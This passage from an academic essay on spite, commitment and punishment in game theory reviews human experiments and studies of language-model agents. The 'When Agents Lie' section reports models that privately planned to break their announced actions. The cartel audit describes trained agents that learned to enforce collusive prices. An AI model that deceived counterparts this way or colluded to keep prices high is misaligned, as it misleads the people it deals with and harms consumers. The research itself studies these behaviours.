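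Macé and colleagues want concrete tests for spite but see a difficulty in designing them. Some punishment is useful, so researchers first have to decide what would be strong evidence that an agent is spiteful and not just punishing for good reason. A fight in a one-shot, hidden encounter is fairly good evidence, since it can't deter anyone, but it isn't conclusive. An agent that learned to punish in long relationships may carry the habit into a single meeting, as people may do. Harming an entrant that stayed out is stronger evidence, since an agent trying to deter entry has no good reason to punish staying out.

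### Language models that pay to harm

The closest thing to these payoff variations in language models is the points game in *neuralFOMO*. Eight models each chose from a menu that set their own points and a rival's. One menu was supposed to hold the gap constant:

| Option | Model gets | Rival gets | Model's lead | Compared with the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | costs 1, removes 5 |
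| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | costs 3, removes 3 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 | costs 4, removes 4 |

This menu helps to explain the case from the first section, in which Qwen-3-30B gave up four points by switching from A to C. Inequity aversion could explain leaving A but not choosing C, because a model averse to being behind could have moved to B, which gives up one point for the same lead. For the same reason, *neuralFOMO* is wrong to describe the switch as putting relative position ahead of points. Among the payoff motives, only a σ above 1 favors C over B. But Qwen switched after seeing its rival choose aggressively, so it may have been retaliating, and the evidence is a single conversation.

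Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small consistently chose B. *neuralFOMO* describes Mistral's choices as cooperative, yet B gives the model one point less than A and its rival five points less. Preferring B requires either a σ above 0.2 or an α that exceeds β by more than 0.5.

On a second menu, each step after the first lost the model points and widened a lead it already had. Llama 4 Maverick gave up some points to move to options that hurt its rival badly. Inequity aversion could also explain this, because the experimenters had told each model whether it was ahead or behind overall, and a model that believes it is far behind can narrow the overall gap by taking a larger lead in this round. Without that information, the choice would be good evidence of spite. Some of the choices may also be mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat defended an option on which it lost 3 points and its rival lost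 4 by saying that the rival would finish one point ahead, when the option put the rival one point behind for the round.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. In the second-party punishment game, the model had given its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and the partner had given nothing back. In the third-party punishment game, another player had gained 30 points by taking from someone who lost 50. In both games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. Each model also stated the lowest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game over 100 points.

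| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished for someone else | Lowest acceptable offer (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 percent | 98 percent | 10.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 percent | 59 percent | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 percent | 100 percent | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 percent | 81 percent | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 percent | 95 percent | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 percent | 100 percent | 21.9 |

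In all four model families that Li and Shirado tested, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning version punished its own partner less often than the non-reasoning version. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google also punished less on behalf of someone else, while those in the other two families punished more. Li and Shirado interpret the drop in the OpenAI and Google models as a retreat into individual self-interest.

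Neither inequity aversion nor spite fits the numbers very well. Paying 6 to take 30 from a richer partner makes sense for an agent with α above 0.25 or σ above 0.2. An agent with either weight would also refuse any ultimatum offer below about 17 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished its partner every time but would accept about 9 points on average. GPT-4o is even harder to explain, since it nearly always punished a player who had taken from someone else but usually spared a partner who had failed to give to it. A spiteful agent would find the two punishments equally attractive, and an inequity-averse agent that punished the taker would also punish its own partner. GPT-4o may treat taking as a worse offence than failing to give. Li and Shirado also told the models that future interaction was "uncertain", so a model could have punished for the sake of its reputation.

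*Outraged AI* avoids this problem because its encounters were one-shot and anonymous. It also suggests that models respond to the offence. Punishment jumped when the division of 30 points changed from 15/15 to 16/14, then stayed high as the split became more unequal. The model had 10 points of its own, so the divider was already well ahead of it at 15/15. A rule such as "punish any unfair division" would produce a jump over one extra point, but spite or a dislike of being behind would not. People's punishment rose more gradually with the unfairness of the split.

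*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) also found heavy punishment when it tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one game, four copies of a model contributed to a common pot for ten rounds and could spend one point to remove three from another player. In the median model, agents used punishment in 97 percent of runs. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but here it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53 percent of the points each player could contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

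One would expect this if agents punished regardless of who had contributed, as a spiteful agent would. But falling contributions may themselves have provoked more punishment. The same four players also stayed together throughout, so an agent could have been trying, and failing, to discipline the others. Total spending on punishment can't distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would need to compare each target's contribution with the punishment it received, and then repeat the game with a single round in which each point spent on punishment removes one point from the target.

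### Whether points count as payoffs

Falk and colleagues paid their students in Swiss francs. A language model gets nothing for its points, so a critic could say that α and σ have no meaning for it, and that the model is only continuing a familiar kind of text. The strongest evidence for this is that a model's choices can change a lot even when the payoffs stay the same.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to divide a pot of money with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept everything, so a selfish model should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half. People playing the dictator game give about 28 percent on average, according to the meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf uses as a benchmark. Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers. Every model they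 could fit, except Llama 4 Maverick, showed stronger inequity aversion than people do.

The size of these estimates is not very reliable. The fitted formula has three unknowns: the weight on being ahead, the weight on being behind and the amount of randomness in the choices. The offers determine only how quickly they become rarer below an even split and how quickly they become rarer above it, so many combinations of the three unknowns fit equally well. A cluster of offers at one half does show that the weight on being ahead is above 0.5, the point at which an even split beats keeping everything. But someone dividing a pot falls behind only by giving away more than half, so the cluster is little evidence about the weight on being behind, which is the weight that makes a defender fight.

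The same models offered much less when Cook and colleagues changed the description. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing when the problem was described as a currency trader offering a discount to a buyer, with the same payoffs. Mistral Small 3.1 offered almost nothing when advising "Player A", and about 43 percentage points more when the prompt asked it to be Player A. Inequity aversion as the formula defines it depends only on the payoffs, so it can't explain either change. A model might be willing to give up some of its own payoff to reduce inequality when the problem is described as a bargaining game, but not when the same problem is described as a trade.

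Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Experimenters should therefore shuffle the options and run each version of the entry game under at least two descriptions. If a model fights only when the prompt calls the other side a "rival", its behavior depends partly on that word.

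Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes no choice under either the inequity-aversion or the spite formula, so a model with perfectly stable preferences would choose the same way at both scales. The common finding that larger stakes make little difference is therefore weaker support for the critic than it looks. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rates in a set of prisoner's dilemmas whether a point was worth $50 or $5,000, and Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. The informative test is to change how much the agent must give up for each point the other side loses.

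Models respond to relative prices, but unevenly. In *Outraged AI*, all four models were less sensitive than people to the price of punishing. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to people than the other two did. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose, which no positive α or σ can describe.

Bin Tareaf tested this more directly in an ultimatum game by showing responders a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. In the ordinary version, responders who refused got nothing. In the other, they got 40 points, so a selfish responder should refuse anything lower. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, had its threshold at 40. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B began refusing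 offers of up to 30 in the new version but still accepted 33 and 37, which put its threshold close to the one people use in the ordinary game.

The critic is right about a model like Qwen3-8B. Its choices in this game don't depend on the payoffs, so varying them can't reveal inequity aversion or spite. The objection fails for R1-Distill, whether or not the model cares about points in any deeper sense, because a motive here means only what behavior depends on. R1-Distill's choices also give a small test for spite. At an offer of exactly 40, the responder gets the same number of points whether it accepts or refuses, but refusing deprives the proposer of 60 points if the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. A responder with any spite should refuse, but R1-Distill accepted.

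## Commitment: acting on an earlier threat or policy

A defender that fights its last entrant, when nobody else will ever learn of it, may only be carrying out a threat or policy it adopted before the entrant arrived. The fight looks like spite even if the defender doesn't care whether the entrant loses.

### Three things called commitment

People use "commitment" for an external device, for keeping one's word and for following a policy.

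The defender might hand its move over to an external device that removes the choice, such as a program that submits "fight" whenever somebody enters. An operator could write such a program for an AI agent in a few lines. The agent then decides nothing after entry, so the fight is evidence only of why somebody installed the program.

A defender may fight because it told the entrant "if you enter, I will fight" and would mind breaking its word. If breaking its word is as bad for it as losing k points, accommodating is worth 2 − k and fighting is worth 0, so it fights when k is above 2.

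A defender follows a policy if it works out which rule would have earned it the most had entrants known about it, and then acts on that rule even when doing so loses points. Suppose entrants can read the defender's rule before they decide, and a share m of them enter despite a rule of fighting, through carelessness or disbelief. The rule then earns 5(1 − m) on average, which is more than the 2 from accommodating as long as m is below 60 percent. The defender therefore fights careless entrants too, because a rule of excusing everyone who entered would deter nobody.

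The rule could not have deterred an entrant that had no way of learning it, so fighting that entrant loses 2 points and gains nothing. The most profitable policy is to fight only those entrants that could have known about it. Fighting every entrant still beats always accommodating if more than 40 percent of entrants know the rule and all of those stay out.

In an unseen last encounter, an ordinary defender in the chain-store model accommodates, but a defender with any of these commitments may fight. The program runs whether or not anyone is watching. A defender that gave its word to this entrant would break it by accommodating, even if no one else saw. A defender with a policy of fighting has a reason to follow it even here, because a policy that lapsed in the last encounter would not deter the last entrant.

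An operator's written instruction to fight every entrant doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. The agent could disobey the instruction, so it isn't a commitment device, and the agent hasn't promised anyone anything. Any policy involved is the operator's, so a test of the agent's own commitments should leave such instructions out.

### The announcement and delivery test

The experiment uses a single encounter that nobody else will learn about. In some conditions, the defender can send the entrant a threat to fight. A coin toss then decides whether the message arrives, and the defender learns the result before it acts. In another condition, the defender can't send a message, but it knows that the entrant has seen how copies of the defender behave in the same situation.

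| Before the defender chooses | Selfish, with a program that fights for it | Keeps its word | Follows a policy | Spiteful (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could send no message, and the entrant knew nothing about it | Fights | Accommodates | Accommodates | Fights |
| It sent a threat that never arrived | Fights | Fights | Accommodates | Fights |
| It sent a threat that arrived | Fights | Fights | Fights | Fights |
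| It could send no message, but the entrant had seen what its copies do | Fights | Accommodates | Fights | Fights |
| Its threat arrived, but it can now withdraw in secret at no cost | Accommodates | Fights | Fights | Fights |

The lost message and the record of the copies separate keeping one's word from following a policy. When the message is lost, the defender has given its word, but the threat could not have deterred the entrant. With the record of the copies, the entrant could have known the defender's policy even though the defender promised nothing.

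After entry, the defender can secretly withdraw its threat, which also switches off any program that would fight. A selfish defender withdraws. A defender following a policy refuses, because entrants would ignore a threat that the defender could secretly cancel, and a spiteful defender refuses because it has no reason to spare the entrant. The prediction is less certain for a defender that wants to keep its word. It will still fight if it cares whether it told the entrant the truth, but it may treat the withdrawal as a release if it only dislikes contradicting its latest statement. Withdrawing and going ahead should both require an explicit answer, because otherwise a model that tends to leave settings alone will look committed.

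Defenders that intend to fight may be more willing to send threats. The experimenter should therefore compare all defenders that could send a message with all those that couldn't, rather than select the ones that chose to threaten. The coin toss already makes the comparison between lost and delivered threats fair.

A defender may also fight to retaliate, and an entrant that ignores a warning may provoke it more than one that never received the warning. A retaliator might therefore fight only after a delivered threat, just as a defender following a policy would. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can lower the defender's payoff when the entrant stays out from 5 to 2. After entry, the defender still chooses between (2, 6) and (0, 0), so a retaliator has the same reason to fight as before. But deterring entry would no longer gain the defender anything, so a policy of fighting would serve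 no purpose.

A defender with the rule "fight every entrant" fights in all five rows and looks spiteful. If the entrant stays out and the defender can still give up some of its own payoff to harm it, as in the previous section's test, a spiteful defender would do so and a rule-following one would not. In the first row, the experimenter should also hide which model the defender runs on, because an entrant that knows the model may be able to predict the defender's policy.

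### Threats between people

A threat can change what people on both sides do even when it is free to send. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) added messages to a game like the eight-entrant one in their reputation experiment. After five repetitions without messages, defenders could send each entrant a private message saying whether they would fight. In theory, the messages should change nothing, because every defender would threaten to fight and entrants would learn nothing from the threat.

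In the first period, 83 percent of entrants came in when defenders could not send messages, compared with 38 percent after a threat. Threats reduced entry even against defenders who had already backed down, from 95 to 85 percent. If 38 percent of entrants ignored threats in the running example, a known policy of fighting would earn 3.1 points per encounter, more than the 2 from accommodating.

The same defenders also fought the first entrant about 16 percentage points more often, on average, when they could send threats (16 defenders, p = 0.06). This is weak evidence that they were keeping their word. The threats were private, but later entrants saw the fights, so fighting in the first period still helped to build a reputation. The defenders had also always practiced the game for five repetitions before they could send messages. In Tingley and Walter's other experiment, uncommitted defenders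 learned to fight early entrants more often as they repeated the game, and similar learning could explain the whole increase here.

Defenders who had already backed down provide better evidence, because they had little reputation left to protect. They fought 17 percent of the time when they could send threats and less than 3 percent of the time when they couldn't. The difference appeared in every period, including the eighth, when no later entrant remained to see the fight. Still, even when they could send threats, these defenders gave way about five times in six, so any wish to keep their word was usually too weak to outweigh the loss from fighting.

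Tingley and Walter suggest that some people prefer to be honest or consistent. They also suggest that a threat may show the entrant that the defender understands the game, and that skilled players threaten and follow through for that reason. Randomly withholding some messages would help separate these explanations, because a defender can't demonstrate its skill with an undelivered message but can still want to act consistently with what it wrote.

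### Refusals that hurt only the refuser

Some people act as if bound by a rule even when they have announced none. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, used the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects an offer gives up only their own share and the proposer keeps the rest. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers, and a similar proportion did so in a private version where the proposer never learned of the rejection. In the ordinary ultimatum game, 60 to 70 percent rejected unfair offers.

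Such a refusal is a holdout but not costly punishment, since the proposer loses nothing. Suppose the proposer takes 8 and offers 2. The responder is 6 behind after accepting and 8 behind after rejecting. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting −8α, so no amount of inequity aversion favors rejection. Spite can't explain the refusal either, because the proposer gets 8 in both cases. In the private game, neither this proposer nor any later one learns of the refusal, so reputation with proposers can't explain it.

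Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger and moral disgust work as a commitment device. In their account, these emotions make people disregard immediate consequences and behave consistently, which over time earns them a reputation for being reliably committed. Reputation would then explain why people have these emotions, but not what they hope to gain from a particular private refusal. The calculating defender described above would accept the 2, because a refusal that costs the proposer nothing could never have deterred a low offer. An angry responder seems to follow a cruder rule and refuses even when refusing is pointless.

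Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that these responders may have felt that the experimenters knew their choices. In their experiment, students at the University of Science and Technology of China took an envelope containing their share into a cubicle, where they could pocket the money or leave it in the envelope, either alone or with an experimenter watching. The table gives the share who rejected 2 yuan out of 10.

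| | Proposer would learn of the rejection | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watched | 59.2 percent | 58.3 percent |
| Nobody watched | 52.6 percent | 31.3 percent |

When the proposer would not find out, removing the experimenter eliminated nearly half of the rejections. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining 31.3 percent to negative emotions, which may overstate the role of emotion. In an unpaid questionnaire, students in the fully private condition rejected 35.9 percent of offers that gave them 2, but they also rejected 23.9 percent of offers that gave them 8 and the proposer 2. Anger at unfair treatment can't explain the rejections of the generous offers. The experimenters had also invented the proposals, and some students may have suspected it.

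The strongest evidence against emotional commitment comes from *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), in which people played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game and 24 of the impunity game with real proposers. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80/20 split without knowing which game they were in, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. If anger made people reject unfair offers regardless of the consequences, the two rates should have been similar.

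Responders who would have refused money once as a gesture may have tired of doing so over 24 impunity decisions. But 6.5 percent is low enough that mistakes could account for many of the refusals. People do sometimes refuse money when this harms nobody else and nobody will know, but how often they do so depends heavily on the design of the game.

A private refusal may not involve commitment. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), people's tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with their cooperation, generosity or trustworthiness in other games. Their answers afterwards suggested that they rejected offers to avoid having an inferior status forced on them. A person with that motive could refuse in private simply because accepting would feel like submission.

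The entry game can also have an impunity version, in which fighting still takes 2 points from the defender but nothing from the entrant. The defender then chooses between accommodating, for (2, 6), and fighting, for (0, 6). Spite, inequity aversion and a policy of deterrence all favor accommodating, but a defender that keeps its word will fight if it said it would. A defender that fights without announcing it first is probably following a crude rule or ignoring the payoffs.

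### Holding out in a bargain

The car seller in the first section refused $900 for a car she valued at $700, although the buyer could resell it for $2,000. She may be determined never to accept so little, or only pretending to be. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), a few bargainers are obstinate. Each always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least as good and refuses all others. Ordinary bargainers can each choose an obstinate type to imitate. As in the chain-store model, the few who are really committed make it worthwhile for others to look committed.

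Once both sides have made incompatible demands, they fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede. The car's seller and buyer have $1,300 to divide. Suppose each insists on $780, so that whoever concedes gets $520, and a day's delay reduces the value of any deal by 1 percent. Waiting another day costs an ordinary bargainer 1 percent of $520, or $5.20. If the other side concedes that day, the bargainer gains $260 by having waited. The bargainer is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the other side has a 2 percent chance of conceding each day, and in equilibrium each side concedes at that rate.

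In general, if the sides demand shares a and b of the total and side B discounts the future at rate r, side A concedes at the rate

r(1 − a) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose one bargainer in 20 is obstinate. Only ordinary bargainers ever concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely they are to be obstinate. The chance rises from 5 percent at the start to 14 percent after 50 days and 37 percent after 100. After about 150 days, every ordinary bargainer has conceded. Because ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate ones, an ordinary bargainer can expect only $520, the same as from conceding at once, although an even split on the first day would have given each side $650.

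If the two sides differ, the weaker one may give in immediately. A bargainer is weaker if it is less likely to be obstinate, is more impatient or demands more. Abreu and Gul show that when bargainers can imitate many different demands, delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare, and the more patient side gets the larger share. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* extends this kind of model to threats to walk away. Such a threat is credible because some obstinate negotiators are committed to leaving, and others can imitate them. The threat gives more power to the negotiator who can influence the deadline.

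So an observer can't tell from a long refusal whether an agent is committed or building a reputation for commitment. A better test uses an opponent that the agent knows will never concede. An ordinary bargainer then has nothing to wait for and accepts the $520 at once, while an obstinate one still refuses. Inequity aversion could also cause a refusal, but only if α is above 2, and spite could do so only if σ is above two thirds.

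Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by planting obstinate bargainers. People imitated the planted types, as the theory predicts, although some instead opened with demands that conceded to the planted demand. People also made aggressive demands more often, and had longer conflicts, than the model predicts. Some of this excess could come from people who were stubborn for their own reasons, so a long holdout may not be just imitation.

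With AI agents, an experimenter can plant simple programs that always demand 60 percent, and later replace them with programs that always demand 70 percent. An agent that imitates the programs should then raise its own demand, provided it knows about the change, while an agent with a fixed demand of its own should not.

### What language models do after an announcement

Experiments on whether language models keep their word have mostly used promises to cooperate or simple statements of what the model will do, not threats to punish. Someone who breaks a promise usually gains at the other party's expense, while a defender that drops its threat in the entry game gains 2 points and leaves the entrant 6 points better off. A model that values both honesty and avoiding harm has two reasons to keep a promise, but those values conflict when it has made a threat, so it could keep all its promises without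 carrying out any of its threats.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated what a model plans from what it announces and what it does. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose its real action. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game:

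| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Not above 15.3 percent | At least 96.7 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2 percent | 98.6 percent |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaks were already in the agents' private plans. These agents had planned from the start to do something other than what they announced, rather than making a sincere commitment and later finding it too hard to keep. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements in that game were in its private plan.

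The diner's dilemma shows why the rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of how well agents keep their word. Five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. This resembles a threat that the agent doesn't carry out, although the announcement didn't depend on what the others did.

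When Claude and GPT agents played together, at first both mostly announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By round 3 they were still ordering the expensive meal, but they now announced it truthfully. A truthful announcement shows commitment only if it makes the agent do something it would not otherwise have done. In the entry game, the experimenter can check this by comparing a defender that has sent a threat with one that had no chance to send one.

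The prompts in *When Agents Lie* also favored breaking announcements. They told each agent to maximize its outcome, asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and showed it its private plan again before the final choice. An agent without those prompts might treat its announcement as more binding.

In the other study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played single-round versions of the same six games. The experimenters sampled each decision five times and counted the most common answer, which departed from the announced action in 56.6 percent of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned promise would probably also break one of its own. That doesn't follow, because a person could ignore a promise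 that somebody else made in their name and still keep their own. *When Agents Lie* is better evidence, since its agents chose what to announce and still often did something else.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* classifies some broken promises as sabotage because they hurt both the model and the group, but the motive is not necessarily spite. In the volunteer's dilemma, a model that says it will volunteer and then doesn't may be gambling that someone else will. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses, including the model.

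### Threats that should not work

A policy of carrying out threats can benefit an agent only if the other side responds to them, and language models may respond to almost anything that sounds like a threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the owner gives an agent so that threats will target something harmless. For example, an agent might care as much about a rival burning $100 of the rival's own money as about the rival spending $100 on advertisements attacking the owner. If the agent refuses to give in and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

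To check that the surrogate goal didn't make agents give in to everything, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 101 scenarios. The rival threatened to harm the owner, to burn its own money or to do something pointless, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary tests, models without a surrogate goal sometimes gave in to the pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to them as much as to the real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this before they could test their methods. They suggest that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from, where a threat that looks pointless usually has some hidden force. The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may give in to pointless threats less often.

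An experimenter running the announcement and delivery test should therefore include a pointless threat. If entrants stay out just as often after one, they are reacting to the form of the message, so staying out doesn't show that they expect a fight. The same control is useful for the defender, which could announce "if you enter, I will give up 2 points" in the version where this takes nothing from the entrant. The entrant should be a simple program that the defender knows will ignore the message. If the defender sends the message and then gives up the points unseen, a wish to keep its word can explain this, but spite or a policy of deterrence can't.

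## Ablations and forced deviations in trained agents

An experimenter can save a software defender in the middle of a game, run two copies from that point and change one thing in one of them, such as whether the entrant stays out. This shows what the same defender would have done otherwise, which can't be observed in a person. In an ablation, the experimenter removes part of the agent, such as its memory or its concern for later payoffs, and sees whether it still fights.

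### Copying an agent in the middle of a game

In a forced deviation, the experimenter makes one agent take an action it would not have chosen and observes how the other responds. Suppose a defender has kept out three entrants and the fourth is about to decide whether to enter. The experimenter copies the whole game, including both players and the record so far. The fourth entrant stays out in the original, but the experimenter makes it enter in the copy. This helps in the chain-store model, where a strong reputation deters entry and leaves few fights to study.

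Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies could behave differently by chance. To prevent this, the experimenter gives both copies the same random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. The copies then behave identically until the forced move changes their inputs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists this ability to reset an experiment and change something as one advantage of studying AI agents instead of people.

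The experimenter can also force the defender to accommodate the fourth entrant in view of the later ones, then let it choose freely again. In the chain-store model, an ordinary defender that has backed down has no reputation left to protect, so it accommodates everyone from then on. A strongly spiteful defender still fights the fifth entrant, as does one that follows the rule "fight every entrant".

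### Removing parts of the agent

The table shows what four kinds of defender would do after each removal, if they had been fighting before it. Here, "retaliator" means a defender that fights only returning entrants.

| What the experimenter removes | Reputation-builder | Retaliator | Keeps its word | Strongly spiteful or inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for later payoffs | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
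| Memory of what this entrant did earlier | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Memory of its own threat | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Knowledge of the entrant's payoffs | Continues | May stop | Continues | May stop |

In the last row, the spiteful defender has to guess the entrant's loss, and the inequity-averse defender has to guess the payoff gap. The reputation-builder only needs to know that fighting keeps entrants away. A defender with the rule "fight every entrant" keeps fighting in all four rows.

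Removing the concern for later payoffs produces a myopic twin. With a language model, this can be as simple as writing in the prompt that future payoffs don't count. With a trained agent, the experimenter repeats the training and changes how it gives credit for each action. In reinforcement learning, the credit is usually

payoff now + γ · (payoff one step later) + γ² · (payoff two steps later) + …

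where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. If a fight is certain to keep out the one remaining entrant, its credit compared with accommodating is −2 + 3γ, which is positive when γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0, a fight simply loses 2. An experimenter can also delete a term from the reward and retrain, for example the reputation term in the Clean Up agents' reward.

A defender that stops fighting after information is removed from its prompt may have lost its motive, or it may no longer understand the game. A prompt without the usual history is unlike anything the agent saw in training, and even small changes to a prompt can have large effects on behavior. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained pricing agents. Twelve of them then charged exactly that price in at least 90 percent of periods, instead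 of the price they had learned.

Two checks help show whether a removal has damaged the agent more broadly. First, the agent should still do well on decisions that don't depend on what was removed. For instance, a defender without its memory should still choose a payoff of 2 over 0 in a single encounter if it did so before. Second, the experimenter can make the same removal in a copy of the agent that is instructed to fight every entrant. If that copy also stops fighting, the removal has damaged more than a motive.

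The opposite mistake is to conclude too much from a behavior that survives an ablation. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that pricing algorithms can learn reward and punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. Prices stay high because an algorithm's own later behavior punishes it for cutting its price. Deleting the rival's prices from its inputs may therefore leave the scheme in place.

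### Why a cartel needs punishment

The most thorough use of these methods is Tran and Yu's audit of cartels. A cartel is a group of competitors that keep prices high and share what a monopolist would earn. In the audit's pricing game, two firms each make a product at a cost of $1, and customers buy from either firm or from neither. The table gives profits in cents per potential customer, calculated from the game's demand formula.

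| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $2.00 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| First charges $1.80, second $2.00 | 42.1 | 23.7 |
| Both charge $1.80 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

At the competitive price, neither firm gains by changing its price alone. At $2, both earn 50% more, but each could earn more at first by cutting its price. If the first firm cuts to $1.80 for one period and the second stays at $2, the first earns 42.1 and then 33.3, for a two-period total of 75.4, compared with 66.7 if it never cuts. If the second firm responds by cutting to $1.80 for the next period, when the first has returned to $2, the first earns 42.1 and then 23.7. Its total is then 65.8, slightly less than if it had never cut.

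Two firms may both charge $2 because each expects a price cut to provoke this kind of retaliation, or because both prefer round numbers. Their prices and profits would be the same in either case. Tran and Yu therefore count high prices as collusion only if someone enforces them, and they test for enforcement by forcing a price cut.

### The audit, step by step

Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes and all future random draws. In one copy, they cut one firm's price for a single period, usually by 10 percent. They measure how much lower the rival's price is than in the untouched copy and divide by the size of the cut, so a rival that matches the cut in full scores 1.

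A score above zero doesn't prove enforcement, because a firm that only maximizes its profit this period also lowers its price when its rival does. Such a firm scores between 0.29 and 0.44 in this game, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Enforcement requires a higher score than that, and the cut must not raise the profit of the firm that made it.

In pairs of copies run without forced deviations, models on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Models accessed through OpenAI's service agreed in only 23 to 45 percent, which made those results noisier but didn't bias them.

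The second part uses placebos, agents that can't collude, to show which results arise without any strategy. One placebo has no rival, and another is a myopic twin. Placebos settled a puzzling case in the audit's other game, where traders with private information buy and sell an asset. Some learning programs traded cautiously, as a cartel would, and closed 86 percent of the gap between competition and a cartel. But their myopic twins, which could not take later punishment into account, traded even more cautiously, and neither kind responded to a forced deviation. The caution came from a learning error in which random noise sometimes made an aggressive order look bad and the program stopped placing it.

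Next, Tran and Yu multiply every price and cost by ten. This only changes the units, so agents that respond to their profits should multiply their prices by ten as well. One language model, trained against copies of itself, had charged its cost plus 50 cents, which was close to the competitive price. When its cost rose to $10, it still added about 50 cents, because it had learned to add a fixed number rather than to respond to its profits. The competitive markup was now $4.73, and the model earned about a tenth of the competitive profit.

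Finally, they run the audit on positive controls known to punish. The language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer any clear price cut with one period at the competitive price, scored 1.72, and undercutting it lost money. The audit did worse in the trading game when traders could see only the total of all orders. Noise repeatedly triggered the instructed punishers, and their response to a real deviation was too small to detect. Finding no punishment in such a market is therefore weak evidence that the agents don't punish.

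### Equal profits, different responses

For the main experiment, Tran and Yu trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, against two scripted rivals. One rival always charged the agent's price from the previous period. The other charged the monopoly price of about $1.93 but, from the third period on, cheated about half the time by cutting it 10 to 25 percent. The agent could stop the cheating only by starting a price war, which Tran and Yu define as charging at least 10 cents below both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. Doing this once deterred the rival for ten periods.

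After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. In the first training run of each kind, both pairs charged $2.

| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, relative to the competitive level | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10 percent cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut over nine periods, in units of one period's competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |
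| Training runs that produced enforcement | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

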